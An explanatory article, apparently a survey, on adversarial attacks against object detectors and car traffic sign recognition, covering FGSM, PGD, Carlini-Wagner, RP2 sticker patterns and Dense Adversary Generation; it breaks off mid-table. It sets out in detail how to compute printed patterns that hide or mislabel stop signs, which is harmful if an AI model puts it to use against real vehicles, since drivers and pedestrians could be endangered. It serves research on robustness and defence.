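# Adversarial attacks on object detectors and on traffic sign recognition

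## What does an object detector compute, and what can an attacker make it do?

An object detector is a program that finds and names the objects in a photograph or video frame. For each object it finds, it outputs a box, a class label such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Cars use object detectors to read road signs, among other things. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. Anyone who can compute how a neural network's output depends on its input can alter the input, sometimes too slightly for the eye to notice, and make the output wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the attempt to build one is called an adversarial attack. Researchers have studied this weakness for more than a decade.

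Researchers designed the first of these attacks for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. To cause an error, an attacker only has to raise the logit of one wrong class above that of the correct class.

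A detector outputs a variable number of boxes, each with four coordinates and a label. For a street photograph with two cars, a pedestrian and a stop sign, it should output four boxes, with none on the road surface or the sky. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) attributes the added difficulty of detection over image classification to the need for accurate localisation, which requires processing many candidate locations in every image. Two-stage detectors handle this by first proposing regions and then classifying each one. Single-stage detectors predict boxes and classes together in one pass.

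### One street image through Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is the standard example of a two-stage detector. Suppose its input is a street image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, with a stop sign on the right.

A stack of convolutional layers (13 in one version) turns the image into a feature map, a grid of about 60 by 40 positions spaced 16 pixels apart in the image. Each position holds a list of numbers that summarises the part of the image around it. Both stages of the detector use this map, so finding the proposals adds only about 10 milliseconds, and a change to the pixels reaches both stages at once.

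The first stage is the region proposal network (RPN). At every position of the feature map it starts from nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes (128², 256² and 512² pixels in area) and three shapes (square, tall and wide). That makes roughly 20,000 anchors for the whole image. For each anchor the RPN outputs an objectness score, which estimates whether the anchor contains any object at all, and four offsets that move and resize the anchor to fit the object. If the anchor has its centre at (xₐ, yₐ), width wₐ and height hₐ, and the fitted box has centre (x, y), width w and height h, the offsets are

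t₁ = (x − xₐ) / wₐ,  t₂ = (y − yₐ) / hₐ,  t₃ = log(w / wₐ),  t₄ = log(h / hₐ).

Suppose a square anchor with sides of 128 pixels is centred at (700, 200), and the stop sign is 96 pixels across and sits slightly up and to the right. Offsets of 0.125 and −0.0625 move the centre to (716, 192), and a value of −0.288 for both t₃ and t₄ shrinks the sides to 96 pixels. The adjusted box is a region proposal, which has a score but no class yet. In the 13-layer version, each score depends on a window of the image 228 pixels wide, which extends beyond the anchor, so something beside the sign can change the sign's score.

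Many anchors lie over the same object, so the detector must then remove duplicates. It measures the overlap between two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if box A is 100 pixels square and box B is the same size but 20 pixels further right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. If A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.6, NMS deletes B at a threshold of 0.5 but keeps it at 0.7. Ren and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 at this stage, which left about 2,000 proposals per image, and at test time they passed on only the 300 with the highest scores.

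The second stage classifies each proposal separately. Region pooling takes the part of the feature map under each proposal and condenses it to a small grid of fixed size, so that large and small proposals can go through the same layers. Those layers output a score for every class, one more for "background", and a second set of offsets to tighten the box. The detector then drops boxes with low scores and runs NMS again, this time within each class, so two boxes on the same sign can both survive if they have different labels.

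Training adjusts the whole network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) writes the loss of Faster R-CNN as the sum of a classification error and a box error for the RPN and the same two errors for the second stage. An attacker can try to increase any combination of the four. During RPN training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7 and as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3. Other anchors do not contribute to the loss.

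### The same job in one pass

A separate proposal step takes computing time, and *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) gives that as the reason researchers turned to single-stage designs. The best known is YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* by Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015). The original version resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. For each cell, the network outputs two boxes, each with four coordinates and a confidence value, and one set of probabilities for the 20 classes of the Pascal VOC benchmark. That comes to 30 numbers per cell and 98 boxes per image. The training target for the confidence value is the probability that the box contains an object times the IoU between the box and the true one. Multiplying the confidence by a class probability gives the final score for that class. A threshold then removes low-scoring boxes,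 and NMS removes duplicates. An attacker has no list of proposals to corrupt in such a model, but objectness is still a factor in every score. Later single-stage detectors, such as SSD, use many more boxes, and transformer-based detectors, such as DETR, also have no separate proposal network.

### How researchers score a detector

The usual measure of accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches a stated threshold, often 0.5. Each true box can match only one prediction, so a duplicate counts as an error.

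Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean, over all classes, of average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. As we go down the list of boxes in order of score, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. Suppose a test set contains two stop signs. Box A from the earlier example fits the first sign, box B is a duplicate on that sign, and a new box C, with a score of 0.5, fits the second. After A, precision is 1 and recall is one half. After B, precision falls to one half. After C, precision is two thirds and recall is 1. Average precision is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. It rises to 1 if NMS deletes B. It drops to 0.5 if an attack pushes C below the score threshold, because the second sign is never found.

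Because mAP is an average over classes, it can hide an attack on a single class. If a detector with 80 classes misses every stop sign, its mAP falls by at most 1.25 percentage points. mAP is therefore suited to measuring attacks that damage the whole output, and is of little use for evaluating a sticker meant for one kind of sign.

Ren and colleagues compared proposals selected by objectness score with proposals drawn at random. The 100 highest-scoring proposals gave an mAP of 55.1%, and 100 random ones gave 44.6%. With 1,000 proposals, the mAP was 56.3% with the scores and 55.8% without them. So the ranking matters most when few proposals go forward. Since the detector keeps only a few hundred, an object whose proposals rank too low never reaches the second stage.

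Faster R-CNN reached 73.2% at 5 frames per second on Pascal VOC 2007, and Redmon and colleagues reported 63.4% at 45 frames per second for YOLO. The two groups used different graphics processors, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Still, the speed difference explains why a system that must keep up with video from a moving car may use a single-stage model, and why attack research has to cover both designs.

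### Traffic sign recognition in cars

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance function that finds road signs in camera images and reports what they mean. In the usual arrangement, described in Menon's *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs* (2026), a camera behind the windshield, near the rear-view mirror, scans the road ahead, and the car shows the sign on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display. Some cars also react to the sign automatically. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence of camera-based sign recognition for at least 13.

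Published systems follow two designs. In the simpler one, a single detector treats every type of sign as its own class. In the other, a detector finds signs and a separate classifier identifies each one from a cropped image. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019), in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, chose the second design for a collection with 313 sign classes from around the world. They report that signs are mostly small in street images, that advertisements and billboards resemble them, and that many classes differ only in fine detail. A classifier that works only on cropped signs can learn this detail more easily, which helps explain the choice.

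An attacker's target depends on which of the two designs the car uses. To make a single detector read a stop sign as a speed limit, an attacker must change the class while leaving the box in place. In the split design, the attacker needs to fool only the classifier that labels the crops, but making the sign vanish still requires attacking the detector. Manufacturers do not publish which design they use. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems also commonly include spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it.

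Three datasets recur in the research:

- COCO is a general collection of everyday scenes. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) lists 91 object categories, of which 80 had segmentation masks in the first release, and the stop sign is one of those 80.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, holds more than 50,000 cropped images of German signs in 43 classes.
- LISA covers American roads, and the *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page counts 7,855 annotated signs of 47 types in 6,610 video frames, the smallest only 6 pixels across.

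A detector trained on COCO can find stop signs without further training, which makes them a convenient target. GTSRB contains no street scenes, so an experiment on it tests only the classifier, not whether a detector would find the sign.

Sign recognition is still difficult even without an attacker. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million images of cropped signs in 454 categories. Their benchmark focuses on signs that are still hard to recognize: those from regions absent from the training data, rare signs, and blurred or partly hidden ones. Because a car may misread a weathered or distant sign without any attack, an attack experiment needs an unaltered sign for comparison.

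### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

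Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances commonly used to measure how small a change to an image is. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L₂ is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and L₀ is the number of pixels that differ. They add that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

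Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes to an input can fool neural networks because the networks behave in a largely linear way. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The change in the sum therefore increases with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 input values, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum grows by more than 10.

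Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to a whole network. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the image x gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM moves each value by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker replaces y with the desired label t and subtracts the step to lower the loss for t. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a step of ε = 0.007 changed the predicted label from "panda" to "gibbon" without visibly changing the photograph. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25 and raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A change of that size is visible, but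 people can still read the digits.

FGSM relies on the gradient at a single point, and the loss of a real network curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵏ, y)) )

The projection Π returns the image to the nearest permitted one whenever a step leaves the permitted range, for instance the images within ε of the original. FGSM is the one-step case of PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence is empirical and doesn't prove this, but it helps explain why PGD became a standard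 test of robustness.

The attack by Carlini and Wagner turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a limit on the change and maximising the error, it looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner difference is positive while some other class has a higher logit than t, and negative once t has the highest. The constant κ sets the lead beyond which further gains for t stop counting, so a higher κ yields a more confident error. The constant c balances the size of the change against success, and a binary search finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w, which can take any value.

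Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which earlier work had mostly recommended. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of older attacks from 95% to 0.5%. When a defence stops an attack, the reason may therefore be only that the attack was weak.

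None of the three methods requires a model that classifies whole images. FGSM and PGD run unchanged when a detector's loss replaces L, and the logit difference in f can be computed for any region that a two-stage detector classifies.

### Threat models and attack goals

A threat model specifies what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. In the classifier attacks above, the attacker can change every pixel slightly, which requires access to the digital image after the camera has recorded it. An attacker at the roadside does not have that access. A patch attack changes only one bounded area of the scene, by as much as necessary. The patch is visible, but an attacker can print it and stick it on a sign.

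Liu and colleagues describe the attack as a search for the patch P that maximises L(h(A(x, l, P)), y), where A pastes the patch into image x at location l, h is the detector, and y now stands for the true boxes and labels. They solve this with PGD and let the pixels inside the patch take any value. On COCO images, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels cut the mAP of an undefended Faster R-CNN from 49.0% to about 14%. The patch also affects the detection of objects some distance away, because each position in the feature map depends on a wide area of the image. However, the patches were computed separately for each image and inserted digitally, without printing or a camera, so the figure describes the detector's weakness under ideal conditions for the attacker.

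What the attacker knows matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on another model, the surrogate, and uses it against the target. This can work because models with different architectures and training data often fail on the same adversarial examples, but transfer attacks are usually weaker. A network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened with adversarial training kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, under white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attack. A white-box result on a published detector therefore shows the most an attack could do. Wang and colleagues treat transfer as the realistic case for commercial cars because those are closed systems.

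A detector can also fail in more ways than a classifier, and research on road signs distinguishes three attack goals. One is an appearing attack, which makes the detector report an object that is not there, such as a stop sign on an empty roadside, and might cause a car to brake unexpectedly. It succeeds if one false box passes the score threshold and survives NMS. Another is a misclassification attack, which changes the label but leaves the box in place. In a two-stage detector, the attacker must keep the objectness score high while shifting the second stage's class scores.

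A hiding attack stops the detector from reporting a real object, so a car may drive through a stop sign without a warning. In Faster R-CNN, the attacker can lower the objectness scores until no proposal for the sign reaches the second stage, or let the proposals through and push the second stage towards classifying them as "background". The attack fails if even one box with the right label survives, and the detector starts with several good candidates. Two neighbouring anchors with sides of 128 pixels, 16 pixels apart, have an IoU of 0.78. If a sign exactly fills one of them, the four nearest anchors of the same shape also pass the 0.7 threshold for counting as an object in training. NMS normally deletes such duplicates because they overlap a higher-scoring box. If the attack suppresses that box, NMS keeps the next best one, and the attacker has to suppress that one too.

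## Why did altered stop signs that fooled classifiers fail against detectors?

In 2017, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether altered stop signs were a danger to cars. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues made stop signs that two classifiers labelled as speed limit signs, even in video from a moving car (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, 2017). A group at the University of Illinois then ran two detectors on pictures of the same signs, and both still found stop signs. The group argued that an attack on a classifier is poor evidence about detectors. Two months later, three of its four members built a stop sign that one of the detectors often missed.

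### How RP2 computes a pattern for a sign

Evtimov and colleagues named their method Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, it searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label, but the change has to survive printing and photography. RP2 looks for the change δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + (1/k) Σᵢ J( f(xᵢ + M·δ), y* )

The last term makes the pattern fool the classifier. J is the loss of the classifier f for the wrong label y*, for example "Speed Limit 45". RP2 averages this loss over k photographs xᵢ of the sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, so a pattern that works in only one photograph has a high average loss.

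M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones that cancels every change outside a permitted area. The permitted area is the whole octagon for a poster that covers the sign, and only the sticker locations for stickers. The background stays unchanged in both cases because an attacker at the roadside cannot control it. The term λ‖M·δ‖ penalises large changes, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour p̂ in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances from p̂ to every colour p′ in a set of printable ones, and then adds up the results:

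NPS(δ) = Σ Π |p̂ − p′|  (the sum runs over the pattern's colours p̂, the product over the printable colours p′)

If p̂ is itself printable, one of the distances is zero and that colour adds nothing to the penalty.

The choice of mask affected how well the attack worked. Graffiti-shaped stickers succeeded only some of the time, perhaps because they covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the label. Evtimov and colleagues therefore ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty on the number of changed pixels, then confined the next pattern to rectangles where the changes had clustered.

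They tested the signs on two small classifiers. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 kinds of American sign and labels 91% of ordinary test images correctly. GTSRB*-CNN, trained on the German dataset with American stop signs swapped in, labels 95.7% correctly. The team photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and kept every tenth frame. They then cropped each picture to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, the input size for both classifiers. The table shows how often the classifier gave the label the attackers wanted.

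| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Photographs | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Rectangular stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 |
| Rectangular stickers (new pattern) | GTSRB*-CNN | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 |

LISA-CNN labelled the unaltered stop sign correctly in every photograph and frame, so the errors came from the patterns. The rectangles failed mainly in frames taken within about 5 feet of the sign, too close for a car to react. The samples are small, and all the video comes from one straight track. The team also adjusted the printed stickers by hand, so the success rates don't reflect the formula alone.

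### The same signs in front of two detectors

The Illinois group had already argued in July 2017, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), that such attacks posed little threat. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, printed them on office paper and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered with an iterative form of FGSM, against 65% of the unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres, the attack made almost no difference, with YOLO detecting 27% of the altered prints and 28% of the unaltered ones, but YOLO was also missing most of the unaltered prints at that distance.

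Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO labelled one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in the rest. They concluded that a car could be protected by a simple majority vote over recent frames.

The attack in these experiments was weak. It pushed all of YOLO's output numbers towards zero, including the box coordinates, and the group conceded that much of this effort went into numbers unrelated to the stop sign. It also computed each pattern for a single view. Within days, Athalye (2017) addressed this second weakness in *Robust adversarial inputs*. He altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, and showed that enlarging the picture by only 0.2% removed the effect. He then optimised the picture over many random zooms, rotations and shifts at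 once, and the new version fooled the classifier under all of them. This was an early use of expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. But Athalye, like RP2, had attacked a classifier, so the question about detectors remained open.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested publicly available versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 paper's photographs and videos, and reported the results in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph. In the videos, both detected the signs with posters and stickers about as well as real signs. Both missed some small, distant signs, and YOLO began missing them sooner than Faster R-CNN did. YOLO did better on full-resolution versions of the videos, which Evtimov and colleagues supplied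 later. The paper gives no detection rates. Lu and colleagues considered the effect so strong that there was "no point in significance testing".

They gave four reasons why RP2's test was a poor stand-in for a detector.

Cropping a picture to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. Signs 200 and 40 pixels wide both end up 32 pixels wide. A sign seen from 60 degrees to the side looks half its true width, but stretching the crop to a square largely undoes this. The stickers then land in almost the same place in the classifier's input every time, and the main remaining difference is a loss of detail. The RP2 paper does not describe its cropping precisely, so Lu and colleagues inferred from the boxes in its pictures that the crops were tight.

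A detector has to find the sign's box itself, and the box it predicts is rarely exact. Benchmarks often accept an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, which a square box still has when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. In a crop 32 pixels wide, that is a shift of almost 11 pixels. A pattern that fools a detector would therefore have to work at many positions and sizes within the box.

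Low resolution may have made the classifiers easier to fool. A 32 by 32 image has about 1,000 pixels, nearly all of them on the sign, so an attacker may need to change only a few. In the original YOLO detector, each of the 49 grid cells covers 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as that entire image.

A detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which the attacker has not altered. The July experiments provided some evidence for this, as YOLO's detection rate fell from 30% to 11% when the group cropped ordinary street photographs to the stop sign.

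They claimed only that there was "no evidence as of writing" that anyone could build a physical object that fools a detector, and said they were not claiming detectors are immune. They thought a pattern that works occasionally, under the right viewing conditions, was more likely to exist than one that works from most positions.

The altered signs may have failed simply because the October test was a transfer attack, which none of the four reasons takes into account. RP2 had computed its patterns for two small sign classifiers, and YOLO and Faster R-CNN are different networks with different training data. Evtimov and colleagues had made new stickers for their second classifier, so nobody had shown that the first set would fool even another classifier. Both detectors were also trained on COCO, which has no class for speed limits, so neither could have given the label that the patterns were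 meant to produce. The failure is good evidence that these signs did not fool these detectors, but much weaker evidence that the structure of a detector was the cause.

Lu and colleagues also went too far when they wrote that no application needs a classifier for closely cropped signs. Some published systems, including the one by Ertler and colleagues, pass crops from a detector to a separate classifier. RP2's test resembles the classifier stage of such a system, although a real detector's crops would still be imprecise.

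### An attack computed on the detector itself

Finding out whether detectors resist such attacks required computing a pattern against a detector. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry did this for Faster R-CNN, with full access to the model, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

They filmed 22 videos of a camera approaching a stop sign and took five frames from each. They used twelve videos to compute the pattern, five to decide when to stop the computation, and five to test the result. In every frame, they marked the sign's eight corners by hand and matched them to the corners of a flat master image, T. Because a stop sign is flat, these matches are enough to work out where each point of T appears in the frame. The program could then paste any version of T into each frame at the right size and slant, and scale the changes to the sign's brightness there.

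The whole frame then went through Faster R-CNN, which had to find its own boxes. The attack minimised

Φ(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ s( I(Vᵢ, T) )

Here I(Vᵢ, T) is frame i with the pattern pasted in according to its viewing conditions Vᵢ, s is the detector's score for "stop sign", and N is the number of frames. When a frame contains several stop-sign boxes, the formula in the paper uses the highest score among them, but according to the text, the mean gave slightly better results.

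At each step, the program computed the gradient of the score in every frame, mapped it back onto the master image and averaged it over the frames. It then used only the sign of the result:

T ← T − ε · sign(∇Φ(T))

The step ε was one unit on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255, the smallest possible, and the search took hundreds or thousands of steps. (The paper prints a plus sign, but lowering the score requires a minus.) Larger steps based on the full gradient tended to stall. Lu and colleagues suggest that resizing between frames loses part of the signal, and that the gradient of a deep network changes direction so often that it is unreliable over longer distances.

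They made three patterns this way. Pattern 1 could differ freely from a normal stop sign, while pattern 2 was penalized for differing. Both searches stopped once the pattern fooled the detector in 90% of the validation frames. Pattern 3 had the same penalty as pattern 2, but its search ran for a large fixed number of steps and produced a far more distorted sign.

Faster R-CNN missed the sign in all 25 test frames when pattern 1 was pasted in digitally, and in 24 of them with pattern 2. Pattern 3 was tested on only 12 frames, all with sky behind the sign, and hid it in every one. By the paper's own counts, YOLO still found the sign in 21 of the 25 frames with pattern 1 and in 24 with pattern 2, although the abstract reports success against YOLO as well.

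Lu and colleagues then printed the patterns at full size, each in a darker and a lighter version, stuck them to a real stop sign and filmed them from a passing car. Over all the outdoor frames, only pattern 3, the most extreme, worked. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with that pattern in 37% of frames and an unaltered sign nearby in 74%. The corresponding rates were 65% and 58% for pattern 1, and 43% and 48% for pattern 2.

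The totals are hard to interpret, however, because the unaltered sign was smaller than the printed ones (20 inches against 30) and Faster R-CNN often missed it against the sky. The paper's detailed counts give a clearer picture when added up by background:

| Detected by Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, trees behind | Unaltered sign, trees behind | Altered sign, sky behind | Unaltered sign, sky behind |
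|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 58 of 81 (72%) | 80 of 81 (99%) | 62 of 104 (60%) | 29 of 106 (27%) |
| Pattern 2 | 26 of 79 (33%) | 34 of 37 (92%) | 60 of 122 (49%) | 43 of 122 (35%) |
| Pattern 3 | 13 of 77 (17%) | 71 of 77 (92%) | 65 of 132 (49%) | 80 of 128 (63%) |

Pattern 3 had a large effect when there were trees behind the sign but only a modest one when there was sky. Pattern 2 also had a larger effect against trees than it did overall. Distance mattered too, and Faster R-CNN detected the sign with pattern 3 in 56 of the 69 frames taken closest to it, so a car would usually have registered the sign eventually, though perhaps late.

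Even the result with trees has other possible explanations. In *ShapeShifter*, a later attack on Faster R-CNN, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that the sign had so little contrast with its background that people would struggle to see it. Lu and colleagues had themselves mentioned poor contrast as a possible cause. The experiment also had no unaltered poster for comparison. In July, Lu's group had noticed that printed stop signs, altered or not, had to be closer than real ones to be detected, partly because the prints were smaller but also because they were blurrier and less reflective. Some of the drop in detection may therefore come from the paper and ink rather than the alteration.

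Lu and colleagues tried confining the changes to one part of the sign, as a sticker would. The pattern sometimes hid distant signs in digital tests but failed at medium and close range. RP2 had fooled classifiers with stickers, so the two kinds of model still seemed to differ greatly in their vulnerability to them.

### Which of the reasons held up

The criticism of close cropping has held up best. Several members of the RP2 team accepted its main point a year later, when they extended the method to YOLO. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) found the original method's variations "insufficient" for detectors and added changes in the sign's size and position within the scene.

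The evidence on box shift is less clear. Lu, Sibai and Fabry needed large changes for every pattern that worked across views, and they took this as a hint that box prediction is a natural defence. But box prediction did not protect the same Faster R-CNN when they attacked single images. A barely visible change to the whole image made it miss the stop sign, and a change confined to the sign made it label the sign a vase. Large changes became necessary only when one pattern had to work in many frames, where the size, angle and lighting of the sign vary as well as the boxes, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. A pattern that worked across frames was also harder to undo. Halving the resolution of an image and restoring it brought back detection in all 10 of the single-image attacks, but in only 8 of 110 frames with pattern 1.

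Low resolution is the weakest of the four explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implies that larger images are easier to attack, because many small changes add up to more, and later measurements mostly agree. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that classifiers generally became less robust as their input grew, although for most attacks robustness also worsened when the input was very small. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average distortion needed for an untargeted attack fell about fifteenfold as image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. Both works measure changes spread over the whole image, so neither rules out that a sticker of limited area fools a classifier more easily at 32 by 32 pixels.

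A detector's reliance on context can also help an attacker. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) describes patches that stop YOLO from detecting a chosen class of object without touching any object of that class. The patches work because YOLO uses an object's surroundings to detect it, and limiting its use of context during training made it more robust to the patches. Unaltered surroundings are an obstacle for an attacker who can change only the sign, but one who can also place something beside the sign may be able to exploit the detector's reliance on context.

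## How is the per-region classifier of a two-stage detector attacked?

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) fooled Faster R-CNN on ordinary photographs four months before the Illinois group's first paper on stop signs. They edited the digital images directly and could change every pixel, so their result is not evidence about printed signs. But like anyone attacking the second stage of such a detector, they had to deal with a classifier that labels hundreds of proposed regions one by one.

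### One object, many proposals

Faster R-CNN still finds a stop sign as long as one of the proposals over it keeps the right label. Bose and Aarabi (2018) conclude in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* that an attack must fool all the proposals at once.

Altering the image also changes the proposals somewhat, because the region proposal network (RPN) computes them from the same pixels. An attack that fools the classifier on every original proposal may therefore fail on the new ones. Attacking every possible box individually is impractical, since an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains about 90 billion of them.

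Non-maximum suppression (NMS) causes a third difficulty, because it either keeps a box or deletes it. If the best box on a sign scores 0.9 and its neighbour 0.6, lowering the 0.9 to 0.89 doesn't change which box survives. The set of surviving boxes changes only when the order of the scores flips or an overlap crosses the threshold. The gradient of that decision is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack, so attackers target the class scores that the second stage computes before the final NMS.

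### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie and colleagues designed their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), for detection and for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. In both tasks, a network classifies many targets in one image. For a detector, the targets t₁, …, t_N are proposals.

DAG first runs the RPN on the original image. It keeps a proposal if the proposal's intersection over union (IoU) with a true box exceeds 0.1 and the second stage gives that object's class a score above 0.1. Both thresholds are low, so even poorly placed boxes become targets. Xie and colleagues left out background proposals for simplicity.

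Each target has a correct label lₙ, and DAG gives it a wrong one, l′ₙ. It draws the wrong labels at random by shuffling the list of classes once per image, so all the proposals on a stop sign get the same wrong label. If f(X, t, c) is the logit of class c for proposal t in image X, the loss is

L(X) = Σₙ [ f(X, tₙ, lₙ) − f(X, tₙ, l′ₙ) ]

Lowering L reduces the logits of the correct labels and raises those of the wrong ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers used a similar difference between logits, but for a single classification.

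At step m, DAG finds the active set, which consists of the targets that the detector still labels correctly. It adds up the gradients for those targets only:

rₘ = Σ [ ∇f(Xₘ, tₙ, l′ₙ) − ∇f(Xₘ, tₙ, lₙ) ]  (over the active targets)

It then rescales the result and adds it to the image:

Xₘ₊₁ = Xₘ + (γ / ‖rₘ‖∞) · rₘ, with γ = 0.5

With the rescaling, the most influential pixel value moves by 0.5 on the colour scale from 0 to 255, and every other value moves by less. FGSM instead moves every value by the same amount, regardless of its influence. DAG stops when the active set is empty or after 150 steps. A target leaves the active set as soon as any wrong class has the highest score, so the assigned label sets the direction of the search, but the detector may end up reporting a different label.

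The attack has no explicit limit on the total change. Instead, it keeps the change small by stopping as soon as it can.

Moving proposals remain a problem because DAG chooses its targets only once, on the original image. Xie and colleagues found that with the usual number of proposals, the detector could still classify new ones correctly. They therefore raised the RPN's NMS threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the attack, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. For example, two boxes 100 pixels square both survive at the higher threshold if one is shifted 6 pixels sideways from the other, whereas at 0.7 the shift must be at least 18 pixels.

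With targets this dense, almost any box the RPN might propose on the altered image lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has already caused the classifier to mislabel. Xie and colleagues expected the error to carry over to these nearby boxes, and the mAP under attack did fall as they raised the threshold. This result is empirical, and DAG does not guarantee that boxes outside its target set will be misclassified. ShapeShifter, the later attack on printed stop signs, handles the same problem by taking new proposals at every step and holding them fixed while it computes the gradient.

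### One step by hand

Suppose three proposals, A, B and C, cover a stop sign, and DAG has assigned the wrong label "clock". The numbers below are invented, and to keep the arithmetic short, the image has only three pixel values and every other class scores lower than "clock" and "stop sign". The "lead" is the clock logit minus the stop-sign logit, and the gradient gives the change in the lead per unit change in each pixel value.

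| Proposal | Stop-sign logit | Clock logit | Clock's lead | Gradient of the lead | Lead after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) | −2.70 |
| B | 3.1 | 2.9 | −0.2 | (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) | +0.10 |
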